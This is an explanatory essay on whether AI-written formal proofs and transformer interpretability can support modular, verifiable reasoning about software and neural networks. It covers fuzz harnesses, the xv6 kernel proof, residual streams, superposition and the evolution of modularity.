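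The property itself, like those that ESC/Java checks, requires no knowledge of what a library is for.

Many harnesses also test a more specific property. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result, and fail if the output differs from the original input. Proving that this harness never fails proves that no data is lost, but not that the library compresses anything, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

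Proving that a library works correctly requires a description of what it should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard. Such a proof is much closer to what users want, and it was possible because engineers had agreed on the standard decades earlier.

For Python, the project had to write more of the description itself. It built an interpreter for part of the language and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves. The interpreter and CPython then ran 1.7 million random programs and gave the same results on 99.95% of them. The other 850 or so were known edge cases. This comparison was needed because the proof did not show that the formal description was true of CPython.

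Most libraries have neither a standard nor a reference implementation. Their rules are implicit, and breaking one may not cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can send a payment to the wrong account without making any memory errors.

### One read or two

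The project's theorems can also miss memory errors, because a harness usually calls a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues show this with a small library that has three functions: open a block of data, read the next part of it, and close it. The library records the block's size, *cap*, and the current position, *pos*. Before copying *len* bytes, the read function should reduce any request that exceeds what is left, but it compares the request with the wrong quantity:

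```
faulty:   if len > cap        then len := cap
correct:  if len > cap - pos  then len := cap - pos
```

The harness opens the data, reads once, and closes it. During that read *pos* is 0, so the two lines do the same thing and the theorem is true. But another program may read the data in pieces, which is normal use. Suppose it opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice. On the second read *pos* is 40, and the faulty line allows the request because 40 is less than 64. The function then copies bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie outside the block.

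Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with verification harnesses. A verification harness treats its input as a list of library calls, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and skips any call that breaks the library's rules, like reading after closing. Since every legal sequence of calls corresponds to some input, one theorem about the harness covers every program that follows those rules.

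A theorem like this is harder to prove because the number of calls has no limit, so the proof needs an invariant, here *pos* ≤ *cap*. It holds after opening, when *pos* is 0. The correct read function adds at most *cap* − *pos* to *pos*, so the new position is at most *cap*. With the faulty function, *pos* goes from 0 to 40 to 80, and the proof fails at that function, as it should. The proof about the sorted list uses the same method and has the same weakness. C, the language of the example, lets a program overwrite *pos* directly, so the theorem covers only programs that change *pos* only through the three functions.

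Lim and colleagues built verification harnesses for 29 of the libraries. On average, the fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, while the new harnesses used 89.3%. The 22.1% figure may not be typical of all 123 libraries, because the 29 came from those with published proofs. Anthropic published proofs only for programs that needed no patches, and these may have had less demanding harnesses. The measure also records only which functions appear, so even 100% would not rule out the error above. Lim and colleagues also found new bugs when they used their harnesses for ordinary fuzzing, which is more direct evidence that the original harnesses left gaps.

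The researchers have not proved theorems about the new harnesses, which they released as challenges for others. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people could not properly review a harness of that size. Review mattered because an AI agent had worked out the rules for using each library from its code and documentation, and an unreviewed rule might hide a bug by classifying the calls that trigger it as misuse.

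### A kernel with a stronger theorem

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) completed a proof that went much further for one program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes their verification of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students extend in lab exercises. Its code "was not designed or implemented with verification in mind", and they changed little of it apart from fixing 11 bugs. Zeldovich is also an author of the Anthropic project.

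Their theorem describes what a user sees. If the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system may produce is "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. For this to hold, the kernel has to manage memory, switch between processes, handle interrupts and recover from power failures correctly, with eight processor cores running at once. A kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 shows that it does respond.

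| | A typical library harness | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine instructions** | about 18,000 | 8,725 |
| **Lines of proof** | about 600,000 | about 1.6 million |
| **Lines per instruction** | about 33 | about 183 |
| **Property** | never crashes | console output is correct |

(The xv6 proof also covers several user programs, whose instructions the table leaves out, so the difference per instruction is somewhat exaggerated.)

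Claude wrote the xv6 proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications that gave the proofs much of their structure. Their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper, and the work took 102 days. The pair also started with knowledge of the code, since Kaashoek is one of xv6's original developers.

The kernel's own design helped too, because the proof could be divided along the locks that programmers had put in xv6 to stop cores from corrupting shared data. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, an extension of the logic behind the frame rule, which let Kaashoek and Zeldovich reason about one function, core or device at a time. In this logic, a core that takes a lock gains ownership of the data the lock protects and can rely on an invariant about that data, which the core must restore before releasing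 the lock.

Other AI-written proofs of machine code make weaker claims. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, which is much more complicated than RISC-V. The proof covers complete runs of a program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. One glibc routine for comparing two strings had 316 instructions, compared with 14 for its counterpart in a simpler library on RISC-V. The theorem assumes a particular model of processor and does not rule out a crash before the program's main function begins.

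*SafeJIT* (2026) presents a JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote along with its proof. The theorem covers only safety, not whether programs produce the results that JavaScript's detailed written standard requires. Researchers may therefore settle for generic properties even when a specification exists. Proving that an engine meets the full standard would take much more work, even if the code were written to be verified.

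### An objection from 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification could never give programmers the confidence that proofs give mathematicians. Mathematicians learn to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other and using the theorem in other work, and they often find mistakes as they do so. Nobody would do this for a program's proof, which is long, dull and useful for only one program. De Millo and colleagues also argued that people's requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification has to be informal too, and no proof can cover it.

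Proof checkers answer much of the complaint about unread proofs. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to read 600,000 lines of Rocq. The argument about specifications is as strong as it was in 1979, and it is more urgent now that proofs have become easier to produce. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes engineers' new interest in verification mainly to AI coding, partly because people no longer understand the programs that AI agents write for them. Without that understanding, they are less able to judge whether a specification fits the program's purpose.

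Several writers concluded in 2026 that the hard part of verification had changed. Lim and colleagues think it is now deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that it lies in specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise a software package and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, but it did not establish that the package was correct.

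Keles notes that a bug report describes one failure, which a person can check by repeating the test. A proof makes a claim about every input, so a single mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undermine all of it. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Naming them is harder for software closer to its users. Correct behaviour can be defined fairly exactly for a database, but for a user interface it depends on taste.

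Models sometimes contain mistakes. While using the official formal model of RISC-V, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in it and one in the tool that translates the model for another proof assistant.

### The optimists' reply

Leip replies that engineers have to check a model and a proof checker only once for all the programs they verify, and that the statements about each program are much smaller than the proofs. The argument is strong for models, and the RISC-V bug supports it. *SafeJIT* relies on the same family of processor models as the xv6 proof, and each new project that uses them is another chance to find a mistake. This repeated use resembles the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought verification lacked.

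The size of a statement is a less reliable guide to how easy it is to judge. The harness with the single read is only nine lines long, but to find the problem a reader has to notice that a second call is missing.

AI may also write the specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs. But benchmark problems come with a description of what the program should do, which old libraries often lack. Stricter tests also lowered the scores of other models on Verus-SpecGym.

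Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes generating specifications for a whole type of task at once. When a model translates code from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, a tool can derive from the original a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Many changes to large programs are also meant to preserve existing behaviour. This approach avoids the specification problem when people want the old behaviour, but when they don't, it turns the original's faults into requirements.

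### Which premises this evidence weakens

Claude, with varying amounts of human help, proved substantial properties of programs whose developers had given no thought to proofs. This somewhat weakens the premise that usable interfaces come from design, since programs evidently do not need to be designed for proof. But people had still designed these programs, and the provers could use the functions, locks and calling conventions they had introduced for other reasons. None of the evidence comes from programs without such structure.

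The premise that a large program must be divided at interfaces to be verified still mostly holds. A harness of 18,000 instructions that calls a library in one fixed way is small compared with Excel or Chromium, and the xv6 proof was divided throughout. But the division can now come after the code is written. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added intermediate specifications to a finished kernel, and AI agents can do a growing share of that work.

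A proof still needs a specification from outside the program, but that specification may be as simple as "never crashes". Such a specification is less helpful for trained networks, because they usually perform the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever their weights are. A proof that the program running a network never crashes would therefore hold for almost any weights of the same shape, including random ones.

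## The residual stream and superposition: how transformers share internal space

A proof about what a transformer has learned must be about its weights. To divide that proof into parts, researchers need to know which parts of the network can affect which others. Almost every part can affect every later part, because all the layers communicate through one shared vector.

### One running vector

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector x and adds its output to it: x ← x + f(x). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens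 of thousands in large ones.

Attention heads read the stream at one token and add to the stream at another. The neurons are in separate layers, called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token by itself. A neuron reads the stream using a list of input weights. It then multiplies its list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

Suppose the stream is (2, 0, 1), and an early neuron has an activation of 3 and output weights (0, 1, −1). It adds (0, 3, −3), which makes the stream (2, 3, −2). A later neuron with input weights (1, 2, 0) receives 1·2 + 2·3 + 0·(−2) = 8. Without the early neuron it would have received 2. The difference of 6 is the early neuron's activation times an effective weight of 2. To get the effective weight, we multiply the later neuron's input weights by the early neuron's output weights entry by entry and add the results: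 1·0 + 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2.

The same calculation works for whole layers. If an earlier layer with activations a adds W_out·a to the stream, a later layer with input matrix W_in receives

W_in(x + W_out·a) = W_in·x + (W_in·W_out)·a

The matrix W_in·W_out therefore contains the effective weight from each neuron in the earlier layer to each neuron in the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. Virtual weights describe only direct effects, and an earlier neuron can also affect a later one through the layers in between.

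These connections can outnumber a model's weights. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about its neurons. The 36 layers form 630 earlier–later pairs, and each pair of layers contains about 151 million pairs of neurons. That makes 95 billion pairs of neurons, about 12 for every weight, before counting attention heads. A design structure matrix with one row per layer would have a propagation cost of 666/1,296, or 51%, the highest possible for a system of 36 parts that run in a fixed order.

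### Where the comparison with a global array fails

Every layer of a transformer can write to every number in the residual stream, so the design resembles a program whose parts all write to one global array, like the flowchart version of Parnas's index. To prove that an entry in such an array keeps its value, a programmer would have to check every line of code that might write to it.

But the stream has some properties that an ordinary global array lacks. Layers add to it instead of overwriting it, so information stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, which suggests that they cancel information in this way. The layers also run in a fixed order, so two layers can't each depend on the other within one pass through the network. A proof would therefore avoid the circular assumptions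 that complicate reasoning about concurrent programs.

The most useful difference is that parts of a transformer can communicate along directions that other parts do not read. In the three-number example, a later neuron with input weights (1, 1, 1) receives nothing from the early neuron, because 1·0 + 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. A set of such directions can act as a private channel between the parts that do read it. Attention heads are good candidates for using these channels, since each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. For this reason, some researchers look for modules among subspaces. The channels need not line up with individual entries of the vector, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

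The residual stream has too few dimensions, though, for every neuron to have its own direction at right angles to all the others. A stream with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 such directions, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

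Even when two channels are perfectly separate, writing to one can change what a layer reads from the other, because most transformers normalize the stream before a layer reads it. A common method divides the vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is (5, 0) and a neuron reads only the first number. Ignoring the constant, dividing by the length gives the neuron an input of 1. If another layer adds 12 to the second number, the length rises from 5 to 13 and the neuron's input falls to 5/13, or about 0.38, although the first number has not changed.

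The effect is usually much smaller in a long vector. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 100 shrinks the other readings by only 0.5%. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis because it only rescales what a layer reads. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that normalization and the nonlinear layers together let an added vector change what every later layer contributes, so the additive form of the stream does not predict the final effect. This matters more for a proof than for a rough explanation. The effective weights still give the right proportions between direct contributions to a reading, but the size of those contributions depends on everything else in the stream. Normalization does help with proofs by limiting how large a layer's input can be.

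### Three features in two dimensions

A network can fit more features into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data.

A simple case has three features in two dimensions, with vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To store a set of active features, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature, it multiplies the stream by that feature's vector, entry by entry, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Multiplying any two of the three vectors this way gives −0.5, so each active feature lowers the total for each of the others by 0.5.

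| Active features | Stream | Raw readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement recovers one active feature perfectly and two at half strength, but three cancel out, so it works well only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when active. The squared errors in the table are 0, 0.5 and 3, so the expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The alternative of giving two features a dimension each and always guessing p for the third has an expected error of p(1 − p).

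| Probability that a feature is active | Error with all three sharing | Error with one left out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. When features are active only 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error by a factor of 65.

Training produced arrangements like this even though no one specified them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were common, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the networks arranged all five in a regular pentagon. Superposition never lowered the loss in networks without the step that removes negative readings. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far these results would generalize to real networks.

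A network can store only so much in this way and still read it easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once, while a more elaborate decoding method needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. A transformer layer begins with a linear map, so the stricter limit is relevant to what it can read directly.

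### Interference and local proof

The frame rule lets engineers reuse a proof about a routine because the routine leaves all other memory untouched. Features in superposition do not meet this condition. When three features are 120 degrees apart, changing one changes the raw readings of the other two by half as much.

A weaker rule might tolerate small errors. Suppose no two features overlap by more than 0.05 and no feature has a value above 1. If 20 features are active, the reading of an absent feature can be wrong by up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is as large as a real signal. If the errors have random signs, the typical error is only about √20 × 0.05, or 0.22. Training on average loss favours arrangements with small typical errors, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Excluding that case requires proving that only a few features are ever active together, which depends on every part that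 writes to the stream.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained language model by measuring its effect on the loss. Their model is a transformer with a single layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has only 2.9 million weights, but multiplying out the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million effective weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweigh it.

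Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of effective weights that mattered least while raising the loss, which was about 3.3, by only about 0.01. That still left roughly 99 million weights, 34 times as many as in the original model. They suspect the model would look sparser if they described it with better features.

A proof about all inputs could not ignore such weights, because an unusual text might weaken the paths that normally outvote "utions".

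### The case for readable neurons

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. But the two are different, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Superposition can occur in a vector that has no neurons of its own, such as the residual stream, and a neuron may seem to have unrelated meanings for reasons other than superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary learning can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

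Cammarata, who estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, re-examined the original evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

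Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks did not have more neurons that mixed unrelated things, as they should have if lack of space caused the mixing. This experiment is the strongest evidence in the essay because it varies the available space directly, though only in an image network.

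The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle. Switching off the weakest activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

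AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This test covered only strong activations.
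- **Writing:** text composed to match the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative, since it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model needs from the neuron. Telling relevant passages from random ones is much easier. testingthewaters also points out that the results depend on the texts tested, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one that responds to Colorado also occasionally responds to tornadoes.

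The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the writer of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the stream. An automated description based on what makes the neuron fire does not mention the name.

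In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

They used the J-lens to find out what an output meant. It estimates how small changes in the stream would affect the words the model is likely to produce. Because the J-lens averages these estimates over many positions in texts, the 1% figure describes a neuron's usual meaning and could leave out unusual effects in particular contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions contribute enough noise to corrupt the average.

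The readings still have practical value. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The result from Tigges and colleagues about switching off weak activations came from a single model. A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, they found the share of neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000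 to 286,000. All four families of ordinary ("dense") models showed a rise:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase may come from the measure. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. Still, it is hard to call a prediction simple if it needs 286,000 neurons.

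The inneratom-ai group also questions how typical the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left alone a shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept 18% of the neurons, or 12% if they ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens. The group has not tested this in Goodfire's model and does not assume it holds there.

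None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A prediction can depend on a very large number of neurons even if each one is clear on its own, though narrower questions may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of features from dictionary learning. But controlling one grammatical choice is much easier than preserving everything a model predicts.

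Clear neurons do not rule out superposition in the stream either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Qwen3-8B illustrates the need for compression. It has 442,368 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap. Some of that overlap may be harmless, since several neurons might all add the same thing, such as "John".

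### Readable is not the same as encapsulated

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to find out how the rest of the network uses its output. Qwen3-8B has 26 layers after its tenth, so 319,488 later neurons can receive what a neuron in the tenth layer adds to the residual stream. To replace that neuron without changing anything else, an engineer would have to consider all of them, unless training had set most of the connections to zero.

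As with the sorted list, a proof depends more on the parts that write than on the parts that read. An invariant for a transformer might be that the stream contains a strong "John" signal only when the text concerns someone named John. Showing that one neuron meets this condition would not prove the invariant, because any earlier component whose output overlaps with the "John" direction can also change the signal. Only a few components could do so in a private channel, but thousands might in a crowded stream.

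Later layers also do not check that what they read is within its normal range. *Neuron Persona Library* separately added and subtracted each neuron's output direction in Qwen3-8B's stream, each time asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it say that it was a smallpox virus. The study usually began with changes 25% larger than the stream itself and used only that one question, so it reveals little about ordinary behaviour. But a contract for the later layers would have to exclude such inputs explicitly, and a proof would then have to show that the earlier layers never produce them.

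A direction may not have a single meaning for the layers that read it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it was added to the stream. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and ordinary text may never produce them, while other directions may behave much more simply. But a contract for a direction would need to state how strong its signal may be and which other signals may be present.

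## When learning and evolution produce modules

Contracts for a crowded residual stream would be easier to write if most groups of neurons were only weakly linked to each other. Developers don't arrange this, but training might produce such modules anyway, as evolution produced separate hearts and livers without a designer. That would count against the premise that usable interfaces come from design.

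### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained why complex things so often consist of parts within parts. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 pieces and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and an interruption destroys only the assembly in progress.

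Suppose the probability of an interruption is p = 0.01 for each added piece. Tempus then completes a watch in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 43 in a million, while Hora completes a subassembly in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Discussion questions from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that this figure is too high by a factor of two. The expected number of steps to add n pieces in a row without interruption is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon had counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, but about 90% of those attempts reach ten.

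Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. His argument assumes that unfinished work falls apart, but a half-trained network does not.

Another of his examples is closer to training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the thief can solve the dials one at a time. Gradient descent gets a separate signal for each weight, but that signal is the slope of the total loss given all the other weights, so it can change whenever they do. It has no equivalent of the click to show that one part is finished.

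### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon illustrated near-decomposability, in which interactions are strong inside parts and weak between them, by imagining a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

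In a building with well-insulated rooms divided into cubicles, each room's temperature is almost independent of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on the other rooms' average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how heat will flow through the building. The thermometer reading is somewhat like an interface, because anyone studying one room can ignore how heat is distributed among the cubicles next door. But the independence is only approximate, and a proof that relied on it would need a firm limit on how much heat gets through the walls.

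Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though they are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. In 1996, the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg explained why modular organisms should adapt more easily. When a gene affects many traits, a mutation that improves one of them will probably damage another. Suppose a helpful mutation has an independent 50% chance of harming each of the other traits it affects. It will harm none of them one time in four if there are two, and one time in 1,024 if there are ten.

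This explains why modules are useful, but not how they arise. Selection favours organisms that reproduce well now, while easier adaptation helps only over many generations. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts the proposed explanations into two classes. In one, modularity gives an advantage that selection can act on, such as stability or robustness. In the other, it is a side effect of evolutionary processes such as gene duplication.

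### Goals that keep changing

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits under two goals, switching between them every 20 generations. The first goal was (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The second used the same two XORs but combined them with OR instead of AND. Kashtan and Alon called such goals "modularly varying."

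The circuits evolved a separate part for each XOR and adapted quickly after each switch. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were tangled and adapted more slowly. Kashtan and Alon found the same contrast in small neural networks that had to report whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both sides or on at least one side, depending on the current goal.

An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron must output 1 when its inputs are 1 and 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 work, and almost all such pairs use both inputs. If a second goal requires an output of 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, the first weight must also exceed the second by 1. Only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both goals, and they ignore the second input. A learner that saw both examples at once would end up with the same weights, so in this case the result depends on the variety of goals rather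 than on switching between them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains mathematically why evolution under such goals can produce modules so quickly.

Changing goals do not always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites whose targets alternated, and found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters tested. Repeated switching between the same two goals might also favour a non-modular network that happens to need only a small change to go from one to the other.

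*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposed a mechanism that needs no fluctuating goals. One set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of an organism, and each new pattern must leave the old ones intact. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* also found that selecting for a second pattern increased modularity, especially in networks with few connections. This mechanism is closer than fluctuating goals to how developers train a language model, since a single set of weights has to handle every task.

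### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether modules could be a by-product of saving on connections, which cost an organism material, energy and time. They measured modularity with a score called Q. For a graph whose edges have no direction, it is:

Q = Σ꜀ [L꜀/m − (d꜀/2m)²]

In this formula, m is the number of edges in the graph, L꜀ is the number of edges inside cluster c, and d꜀ is the number of edge ends in that cluster. The first term is the share of edges inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected if the same edge ends were joined at random. The earlier graph of two triangles joined by one edge has seven edges. Each triangle contains three edges and seven edge ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.18, and Q is 0.36. Dividing the same graph into three pairs of nodes lowers Q to 0.08.

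A network's Q is the score of its best division. Like modularization quality, it is positive even for a ring of identical nodes, so it means little without a comparison.

Clune and colleagues used the eight-pixel task with the fixed goal "left AND right". They ran 50 trials under each of two conditions, and in each trial 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. In the first condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network judged correctly. In the second, it also depended on the summed squared length of the network's connections, but length counted only a quarter of the time.

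| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Median Q** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules** | 0% | 56% |
| **Median share of correct answers** | 98% | 100% |
| **Generations to adapt from AND to OR** | 65 | 3 |
| **Generations to adapt from OR to AND** | 222.5 | 12 |

(The last two rows come from additional trials, using only networks that had reached a perfect score before the goal changed.)

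Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Clune and colleagues also tested switching goals, which at their best produced about as much modularity as the connection penalty did. Combining the two produced more. The penalty also encouraged hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that networks did not evolve a hierarchy without the penalty, even when the task was hierarchical.

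Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range, including some with high connection costs and little modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular networks. In another test, networks had to solve five unrelated XOR problems at once. They evolved separate modules for the problems in nearly every trial with a connection cost, but almost never without one.

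A network can have a high Q even if its modules don't have separate functions. The connection cost also raised Q on a task that had no separate parts, because it needed information from all eight pixels together. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that groups of neurons specialised in different functions only when connections between the groups were extremely sparse.

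### Which conditions hold in training

Training a large network on varied data meets some of these conditions but not others:

| Condition | Ordinary training of a large network |
|---|---|
| **Varied tasks with shared parts** | Mostly present. Text mixes many tasks that share grammar, facts and arithmetic. |
| **A cost on the size of weights** | Usually present, as weight decay. |
| **A cost on the number or length of connections** | Absent. In standard matrix multiplication, a zero weight takes as much time and memory as any other. |
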